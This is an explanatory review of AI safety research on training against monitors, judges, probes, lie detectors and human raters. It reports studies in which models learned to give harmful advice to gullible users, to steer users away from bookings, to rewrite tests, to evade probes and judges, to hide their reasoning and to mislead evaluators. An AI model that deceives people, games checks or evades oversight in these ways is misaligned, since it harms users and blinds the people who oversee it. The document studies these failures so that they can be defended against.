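Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved badly except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot told a chef who had given up heroin that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

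The behaviour sometimes spread to tasks that were not part of the training. A chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings. Its average rating in the booking task was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model.

### Four designs for the veto

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried four designs. In the simplest, they used a generic prompt to ask the judge whether the chatbot's responses were harmful, problematic and inappropriate. If the judge answered yes, they removed the conversation from the training data.

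The second design replaced the generic question with a written constitution, a list of principles under ten headings that covered subjects such as honesty, privacy and discrimination. The judge had to flag any violation.

The third asked for a harm rating from 1 to 5 and calculated an average from the judge's probabilities:

harm = Σ k · P(k), for k from 1 to 5

The judge vetoed any conversation with a harm score above 2. If it gave a 60% probability to a rating of 1 ("harmless") and 40% to a rating of 4, the score would be 2.2 and the judge would veto the conversation, even though "harmless" was the most likely rating. The cut-off roughly matched the level of harm the chatbot caused in therapy-talk before training.

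These three designs are forms of screening. The fourth used the generic prompt but added vetoed conversations to the negative examples.

### What the vetoes changed

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no design was clearly the best. The five-point scale and the negative examples each had advantages, so Williams and colleagues also combined them, but the benefits didn't reliably add up. Vetoes still worked somewhat better than the other remedy they tried, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, which had little effect on harm even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

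In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. The chatbot trained without a veto invented dates and a price of $50. The one trained with a veto didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass.

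Williams and colleagues had expected the veto to work here. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But the chatbot already steered some users away from booking when it was trained without a veto, and once the judge removed the false claims, training shifted towards this steering, which the judge still allowed. This is an example of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem in a language model. Steering is also harder to discover, because a user who has lost interest has no reason to check, whereas a user with a false confirmation will eventually find that there is no booking.

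The judge, GPT-4o-mini, failed partly because the veto prompt did not specifically describe steering. The same model also measured the results, and it could detect steering when its prompt did describe it. A developer could add that description to the veto prompt, but only after discovering the behaviour.

### Learning harm from conversations that pass

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto failed in a different way. The judge detected most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much less harmful than the average, but the chatbot still became harmful. In therapy-talk, the judge eventually vetoed almost 100% of conversations.

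Williams and colleagues think the chatbot learned from borderline cases. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more encouraging replies got higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from this difference to replies far more extreme than any it had trained on.

A simplified model shows how this can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. Let x measure how strongly a reply encourages harmful behaviour, and suppose that the chatbot's replies follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The slope of a reply's log-probability with respect to m is then x − m. The judge vetoes every reply above 2. If a passing reply at level a becomes a positive example and one at level b a negative example, their combined push on the mean is

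(a − m) − (b − m) = a − b

The mean cancels out. As long as users prefer the more encouraging of the two, a is greater than b and training pushes the mean up, even when the mean has reached 4 and the judge vetoes 98% of replies.

Using vetoed replies as negative examples adds a push in the other direction that weakens as the chatbot gets worse. When the mean is 1, vetoed replies average about 2.5, so each one pushes the mean down with a strength of about 1.5. When the mean is 4, nearly every reply is vetoed, so the vetoed replies average only slightly more than 4 and the push falls to about 0.06. KTO weights its examples in a more complicated way, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

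A stricter cut-off doesn't remove the problem, because the replies below it still differ in how harmful they are. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing all harmful examples from the data may not be enough. Developers may also have to ensure that slightly more harmful replies don't consistently get better ratings than slightly less harmful ones, which the researchers consider much harder. A penalty that grows with the harm score could reverse that ranking, but only if the judge can tell mild cases apart.

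A judge that fails as a training filter can still be useful. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the same judge could have blocked most of the finished chatbot's harmful replies before users saw them. A veto rate near 100% would also have been a warning to any developer tracking it. Neither safeguard would have helped much in the booking task, because the judge didn't recognise the steering.

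### Singling out susceptible users

In the main experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning they rated the chatbot highly for encouraging a harmful choice. The others preferred to be talked out of it. The chatbot received notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

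Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm with them and behave appropriately with everyone else. Its average ratings show how it adapted:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model's scores on general tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would see about 20 with gameable users.

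The chatbot didn't need the word "gullible" to learn the harmful behaviour. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes mentioned only a liking for red or blue, and the chatbot learned the behaviour faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the chatbot more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart by their next reply. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

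Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. If a service collects a million rated conversations and 2% come from gameable users, that is 20,000 examples, which may be plenty to learn from.

### Why anonymous assessors are harder to target

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually doesn't know which paid annotator will judge an answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on average across all of them.

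The ratings in the table show roughly how much this protects. Suppose the chatbot can't tell gameable users from the rest, so it must treat everyone alike. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that always encourages harm gets an average rating of 1.6, while the original gets 6.7. Always encouraging harm would get a higher average rating only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. The threshold would be lower for milder flattery that the other users hardly mind.

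Anonymity would not have helped in the booking task, where every user disliked errors and could not see the tool's output, so the chatbot did not have to tell users apart. Anonymity also protects less when annotators chat with the model before rating it, because their messages can reveal what they are like. Researchers have also found that training can produce answers that mislead paid human evaluators.

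The veto judge had no such protection. It was the same model with the same prompt throughout each run, so any trick that fooled it once was likely to keep working. Rotating judges with different prompts might have made steering less reliable, but Williams and colleagues didn't test this.

### How far the result carries

The environments are artificial in ways that favour manipulation. The booking tool always fails, and users who take a harmful action always enjoy it at first. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. In the main experiments, conversations lasted at most two turns because training on up to ten was unstable.

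GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and today's judges are much more capable. A better judge might well have recognised the steering. It would have helped less in therapy-talk, where the judge already caught most of the harm and the chatbot learned from the harm it missed. Letting the judge read the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to its notes about the user, thousands of doctors were certain the drug in question would kill him.

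No published study appears to have repeated the veto comparison with a stronger judge or with real users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the training without vetoes in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the environments, made half the users gameable, and used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models again learned to treat gameable users worse, but the extent depended on the model and the task. Larger models tended to be less harmful in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm) and more harmful in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

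The difference came partly from how larger models responded to cues. They became more careful when the prompt cast them as therapists, but they were also better at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wanted validation. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, so the protection in therapy-talk came from safety training and not from size alone.

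The training method may also matter. GRPO compared five answers to the same prompt, so a harmful answer had to be fairly common before training could reinforce it. KTO picked the ten best of 160 conversations, so it could select rare harmful answers. Eshuijs and colleagues also checked their evaluation judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against their own ratings of 150 responses. It ranked the responses about as consistently as they did, but rated harmful advice as less harmful. With a fixed cut-off, a judge like this could rank conversations correctly and still let too many harmful ones through.

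The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained chatbots on this prediction alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Both chatbots scored lower on helpfulness and safety than one trained without hearts. Too much weight on hearts could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

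Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward instead. But that reward applied to a separate set of adversarial prompts, not to the answers the model was trained to get hearts for. The study therefore shows that real approval can conflict with safety, but it doesn't test whether a veto would resolve the conflict.

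Some later methods reward models for avoiding deception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a 2026 paper that cites several of them, argues for also considering persuasion that distorts or coerces. Targeting only deception may not be enough, since everything the chatbot said about subtitles in the booking task could have been true.

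## When a penalty suppresses misbehaviour and when it teaches evasion

In the booking task, the veto ended one kind of misconduct and the chatbot moved to another. Wong and colleagues carried out 670 training runs under different monitors to find out what makes this more or less likely, using Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They repeated each condition ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

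Each of their three tasks has a loophole that the model discovers by itself, without any prompt that suggests cheating.

| Task | Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Redefining the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agreeing with patients who suggest a wrong diagnosis |
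| Biography | Points for accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Inventing facts |

Most of the comparisons use the coding task. The model answered without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor could read only the answer or the model's internal activations. One monitor was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which is much larger than the model being trained. Its prompt explained how the tests worked and what reward hacking is, but didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe trained on examples of deception and flattery from unrelated datasets. In the basic design, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

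Neither monitor helped much. Most monitored runs still ended with more exploits than correct answers. Training with the judge made the model only slightly better at honest coding, and training with the probe made it slightly worse.

### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain these failures. Wong and colleagues knew which answers were exploits, so they could build artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing exploits and at improving honest performance.

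For the 90% monitor, the researchers compared the average rewards of cheating and of trying to solve the problem. By the time exploits usually took over, the model could solve about 35% of problems, so the averages are

exploit: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

They describe the last term as the penalty on the 10% of correct answers that the monitor wrongly flags. But 1.25 is the right figure only if the monitor flags 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones. Counting only the correct ones gives about 1.45. Honest work earns more either way, as the deterrence inequality requires.

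The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives an average reward of 1.4 for an exploit and 0.65 for an honest attempt. With this penalty, a monitor with random errors must be about 83% accurate before exploits no longer average a higher reward than honest attempts. These averages are only a rough guide, because the trainer also divided each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. The 70% monitor was therefore a weak deterrent, but surprisingly the real monitors did no better. On a set of known exploits and honest answers, the judge had caught 67% of the exploits and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the honest answers, while the 70% monitor wrongly flags 30%. The most likely explanation is that the judge lost this advantage during training, whereas random errors stay the same whatever the policy does.

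A judge's accuracy before training also did not predict how often the trained model would solve problems honestly. GLM 5.1, another large language model, started with almost the same accuracy as Qwen3 235B, 85% against 86%. The model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but the researchers tested only four. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

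### What the policy learned

A policy can evade a probe by producing text that the probe already misclassifies, or by changing the activations that the probe reads. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues also ran the trained model's answers through the original model and compared the probe's scores. If the probe misses an exploit in both models, the exploit is text that the probe would have misclassified before training. If it misses the exploit only in the trained model, training has changed the activations.

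In every run with a probe penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing blind spots. Its activations shifted later, when exploits were common, and mostly around the layer the probe read. The penalty changed how the model represented its own misconduct even though training received only a reward for each answer and never calculated a gradient through the probe.

One run is more worrying because nothing visible went wrong. The researchers set the probe to be very sensitive, and it initially flagged about 60% of answers. The model never exploited the loophole, so these were all false alarms. Over 400 steps, the alarms fell almost to zero and the model's activations gradually shifted. When the researchers then tested the probe on known exploits, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. A developer would have seen good behaviour and fewer alarms while the probe was losing its ability to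 detect any later exploit.

The trained system evaded the judge through the way it presented its exploits. Exploits that the judge missed were more likely to come with text that made them look legitimate. The share of exploits followed by an explanation rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in monitored ones, even though the judge was instructed not to trust such explanations. Each of these features was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single one accounts for the decline.

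### Whether a second judge is independent

A second judge whose verdicts never enter the reward may also miss evasion. Wong and colleagues tested this on three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, whose accuracy had fallen by 43%. They had the same answers assessed by three judges that the model had never trained against, and accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, extending from 12% to 51%.

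Most of Kimi K2.5's decline in accuracy must have come from exploits that were harder to recognise. Some of the decline could have come from exploits becoming more common, because judges catch exploits less reliably than they clear honest answers. But Kimi K2.5 had caught 87% of exploits in the earlier test, where its overall accuracy was 92%, so its accuracy should have fallen by only about 5 points even if every answer had become an exploit of the same kind.

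The three judges came from different developers, and the system was not trained against them, yet their accuracy fell about three quarters as much as that of the judge used in the reward, so they provided much less than an independent second opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak.

An assessor that uses different evidence may catch exploits that the training monitor misses. *hacktrace* trained a coding model against a monitor that read only the words in the finished files. By step 240, cheating had returned and appeared in 46% of the solutions that passed the tests, and the monitor missed 339 of these 344 exploits. A probe that read the model's activations, and was not used in the training, still flagged 96% of them.

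### How strong the signal should be

To measure how much a monitor contributes to training, Wong and colleagues compared the average size of its penalty with the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before exploits appear:

dominance = average of ( size of the penalty / rest of the reward )

They then varied the dominance by changing the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score.

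Higher dominance correlated with less reward hacking (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more evasion in the model's activations (0.24 in absolute value). Squaring these figures suggests that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% in evasion. The benefit of a stronger signal was therefore clearer than the harm, but a developer who sees hacking fall may never notice the evasion.

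Small or infrequent penalties did not prevent hacking at all. The exploit remained worthwhile even when the monitor caught it, so the model had no need to evade the monitor. At the other extreme, when the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed. The model stopped solving problems and returned useless answers that the monitor did not flag. In one example the researchers describe, nearly all the answers the monitor had flagged were honest, so the penalty was discouraging ordinary work.

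When the researchers screened out the answers that a probe flagged, the activations didn't shift, but the model still learned exploits that the probe already missed. When the judge flagged the answers instead, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

A likely reason for the difference is that a penalty distinguishes between answers that are otherwise equally bad. Suppose two answers both fail the tests and the probe wrongly flags one of them. A penalty gives the flagged answer 3 points less than the other, so training favours whatever lowers the probe's score. Screening discards the flagged answer, and the other gains nothing over it. Screening therefore puts less pressure on the policy to change its activations.

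Screening can fail even when its labels are correct. In ten runs, the researchers used correct labels to remove every exploit, and reward hacking still took over in four. They counted an answer as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the model learned to replace tests. In therapy-talk, the chatbot similarly learned harmful behaviour from milder conversations that passed the judge.

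One remedy is to train the monitor to recognise attempted exploits, whether or not they succeed. *hacktrace* tests this on problems where the model could edit the tests. Its probes scored pairs of answers to the same problem, one with an attempted exploit and one without. Probes trained only on successful exploits gave the attempt the higher score between 13% and 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time. A monitor trained only on successful exploits may therefore leave failed attempts unpunished, and a policy can keep making them until one works.

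### Improved designs in other tasks

The deterrence inequality suggests that making honest work more rewarding would also discourage exploits. Wong and colleagues replaced difficult coding problems with easier ones, raising the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, reward hacking took over in 60% of runs on the easier problems, compared with all runs on the difficult ones. Training for twice as long barely changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit.

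The researchers then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, used easier problems, chose a more capable judge, and screened with the probes.

| Task and monitor | Basic design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction in hacking | Hacking down 22.4 points, performance down 1.2 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Hacking down 23.2 points, no loss of performance |
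| Biography, probe | No reduction | Hacking down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Hacking down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe was still a poor classifier by ordinary standards. It caught 75% of exploits but also flagged 48% of acceptable answers, for an overall accuracy of 61%. The basic version was 62% accurate but caught only 18% of exploits, so a developer who compared the two by accuracy would have chosen the one that failed. The high false-positive rate did little damage here, probably because screening discards the good answers it flags without penalising them.

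In the biography task, the probe caught 68% of exploits before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during it. Easier examples and screening made the probe slightly worse, so they don't help in every task. The improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to an extreme degree, but its biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained without the loophole. The reference text supported 32% of their claims, compared with 49% for that model and 11% for a model trained without a monitor.

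Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some effect on performance. They studied only one small model, on tasks where they knew the loophole and could label every exploit.

### When a strong penalty holds up

*hacktrace* reports the most favourable results for penalties. It trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with prompts that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. Without a monitor, 82–91% of the solutions that passed were cheats. With a probe and a penalty of 2 or 10 times the reward for passing, the share fell to 1–5%. Honest solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Some of these were still wrong, but honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%.

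Weaker penalties worked less well. With a penalty of 0.5, the cheating share was still 81% after 120 steps, because an exploit that the probe detected with certainty still earned a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure earned nothing. With a penalty of 1, the cheating share was 30% after 120 steps but reached zero in longer runs.

These results look very different from those of Wong and colleagues, where strong penalties sometimes made the model collapse. The main reason may be the quality of the probe. The *hacktrace* probe was trained on thousands of labelled exploits on the same kind of problem, and its scores stayed accurate as the policy changed. Wong and colleagues also tried a probe trained on exploits from three of their own unmonitored runs. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, reward hacking never took over and the activations didn't shift.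 In seven new runs with the data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted at least as much as with the original probe.

A strong penalty can therefore work if the monitor already detects the exploit reliably. A developer with thousands of labelled examples of an exploit could often close the loophole instead, so exploits that nobody has seen are the harder problem. The runs in *hacktrace* also lasted at most 360 steps and used one model.

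### Lie detectors in training

A veto can also enter training through the people who label the data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines a scheme in which cheap reviewers prefer convincing lies. Careful reviewers recognise the lies but are too expensive to judge every answer, so a lie detector selects which ones they see.

The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information given to the model. They trained the lie detector, a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the examples. A simulated labeller then compared the two answers to each remaining question. It scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and usually chose the answer with the higher score. The detector had no further role, and the model trained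 only on the resulting preferences.

If the detector missed lies at random and had sensitivity *s*, a lie would be worth on average

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

which is less than the truth whenever *s* is above one third. In the experiments, the sensitivity had to be much higher. With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of answers when sensitivity was below about 70–75%. In one example, a detector with 57% sensitivity produced a model that lied 93% of the time, while a detector with 95% sensitivity produced one that lied 8% of the time. The gap between one third and 70% suggests that the policies had learned which lies the detector misses. They did this through wording alone, because the detector always read the activations of the original model, which training couldn't change.

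The training algorithm also made a large difference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, while GRPO learns from answers that the model generates itself. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector sensitivity. A model that never tries new answers has little chance to find ones that fool the detector, but it also has less chance to find better honest ones.

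The second was KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector sensitivity of about 70%, strong regularisation brought deception close to zero, while weak regularisation led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a sensitivity of about 90%, regularisation mattered much less. Part of the honesty in these experiments therefore came from a reference model that was already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, since developers now tend to use less of it when training models to reason.

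Almost all the answers from the model that had learned to deceive the detector scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a sensitivity above 90%, along with little exploration, strong regularisation and a separate monitor to check for adaptation. But their labellers were simulated and judged only honesty, so the experiments don't show how these measures affect the usefulness of the answers.

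### Penalties on visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it may find a stated plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues made such a monitor part of the reward. Cundy and Gleave report that this training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward, and that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that these penalties can fail to stop the hacking.

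This is another case of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, because cheating without stating a plan still earns as much reward as before. The penalty also makes it harder for developers to detect cheating by reading the system's stated plans.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises later research on when this happens. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the rewards for the reasoning and the outcome agree, conflict or are largely unrelated. When the rewards conflict, the unwanted behaviour can survive while the model stops discussing it. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for defeating a monitor during training makes its reasoning harder to monitor, even after accounting for differences in task accuracy.

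The third study, by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), found that supervising only the final output can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning, and that the effect can spread to tasks outside the training. So a company rule that hides the reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure on that reasoning but may not be enough to keep it informative.

### A monitor score of zero

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low monitor score shows that a penalty has worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems where the reward depended on one visible test. The most common exploit was to hard-code the expected answer to that test.

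Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its final answer, since a model that plans to copy a known answer doesn't need to work it out. Each monitor cut the model's reasoning short, had it answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. One did this at five points in the reasoning and the other only at the 25% mark. Before training, both distinguished exploits from other answers moderately well.

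The researchers trained three models against each version. At the end, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs. Between 9% and 16% of answers were exploits in three of the runs, and between 88% and 94% in the other three, not far below the 98% in a run without a monitor. Runs with the same monitor and settings ended up in different groups because of random variation in training. Average scores were no more informative than medians. Among the runs with the monitor that checked only the 25% mark, the one with the most exploits had the lowest average score.

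In the runs dominated by exploits, the model had learned to delay its answer until after the monitor's check. The penalty made this easy because it applied only to answers that settled earlier than their group's average. If every answer in a group was equally late, none was penalised, even if it was an exploit.

A third monitor, a probe, also gave very low suspicion scores, but for a different reason. It had passed its advance test when it read the activations at the end of the program. During training, it read them after an added question about honesty, and its score there was close to zero from the first recorded step. The penalty was therefore practically zero throughout, so the model had nothing to evade, and exploits became dominant in all three runs.

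The experiment has only three runs per monitor, all with weak regularisation and 120 training steps. One run turned to exploits as late as step 96, so some of the better runs might have done the same with more training. But the experiment shows that the same near-zero score can accompany occasional cheating, almost constant cheating or a monitor that never worked. Only additional tests, whose results never entered the reward, could distinguish the runs with little cheating from those dominated by it.

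## People as assessors

Most of the assessors in the language-model experiments were programs, and most of those did not change during training. People might be harder to fool, because they can notice something odd that nobody told them to look for. But they are slow and expensive, and can examine only a little of what a system does.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues placed a person between a learning agent and the game it was playing. Two of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, they replaced its action with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate their decisions took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

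Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. An overseer could prevent any of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that earlier training had taught to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

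Road Runner was harder partly because agents can score more by dying at a precise moment, which lets them replay part of the easy first level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, which chases it. The classifier probably missed this position because it looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

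The researchers then checked the classifier's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes. Deaths fell by a factor of 20. The overseers' mistakes mattered this much because the agent kept searching for actions the classifier didn't block.

In a comparison, agents that received the penalties without having their actions blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. When a single failure is unacceptable, an assessor therefore has to keep blocking actions as well as penalising them.

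Saunders and colleagues also calculated the labour:

overseer's time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, human oversight took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). It was this short only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. A person has to watch a better-behaved agent for longer to see the same number of attempts. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If it had behaved this well from the start, teaching the classifier to recognise the bottom of the screen would have taken about 110 days of oversight. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year.

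Later work in robotics tries to get more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the moment a person takes over from a robot as a negative reward, so her correction doesn't have to be close to ideal. In the method *UniIntervene++* itself proposes, an agent that learns alongside the policy decides when to intervene, with a person as a backstop. This saves labour, but an automated assessor then makes most of the decisions, and it may have blind spots like those of the Road Runner classifier.

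### The robot hand and the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the human labour by asking for feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Contractors compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

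The results varied with how well people could judge a short clip. In the racing game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent learned more than it did from the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. These mistakes mostly slow learning. Everitt and Hutter's example of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object shows a different kind of error. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had placed its hand between the camera and the object. Anyone who watched the clip saw the same misleading picture, so hiring more raters would not have helped.

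The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This gave the raters better evidence without changing the raters themselves. The fix also required someone to notice the trick, which is easy with a robot hand and much harder with a long argument or a complicated program.

### Training on human-like feedback

The most detailed study of how training affects human assessors is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

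In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them which model had produced an answer.

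The training reward came from substitutes for human verdicts. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they first observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward therefore required a program to pass only the two easiest tests for its problem, although the dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem.

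Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed the verdicts considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

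Wen and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate, but for a veto these errors are misses, meaning wrong answers that the assessor accepted. The programmers caught about 70% of the model's wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. Readers assessing answers from the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

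The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the original model's program failed the evaluators' first test, although it passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests for that problem. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests.

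As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people approved increased much less than under the flawed reward. In the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because nothing rewarded the model for making them persuasive. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

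The evaluators became less accurate, even though their verdicts were never used in training, because they shared weaknesses with whatever supplied the reward. The same thing happened to the held-out judges in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. A developer who uses human raters to check a reward model's work may therefore get less independent evidence than she expects, especially if the reward model learned from similar raters.

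### What remains after the critique

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that Wen and colleagues' training setup was so faulty that its results are weak evidence about ordinary training. They don't dispute that human feedback can reward misleading answers, and Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiments that found this.

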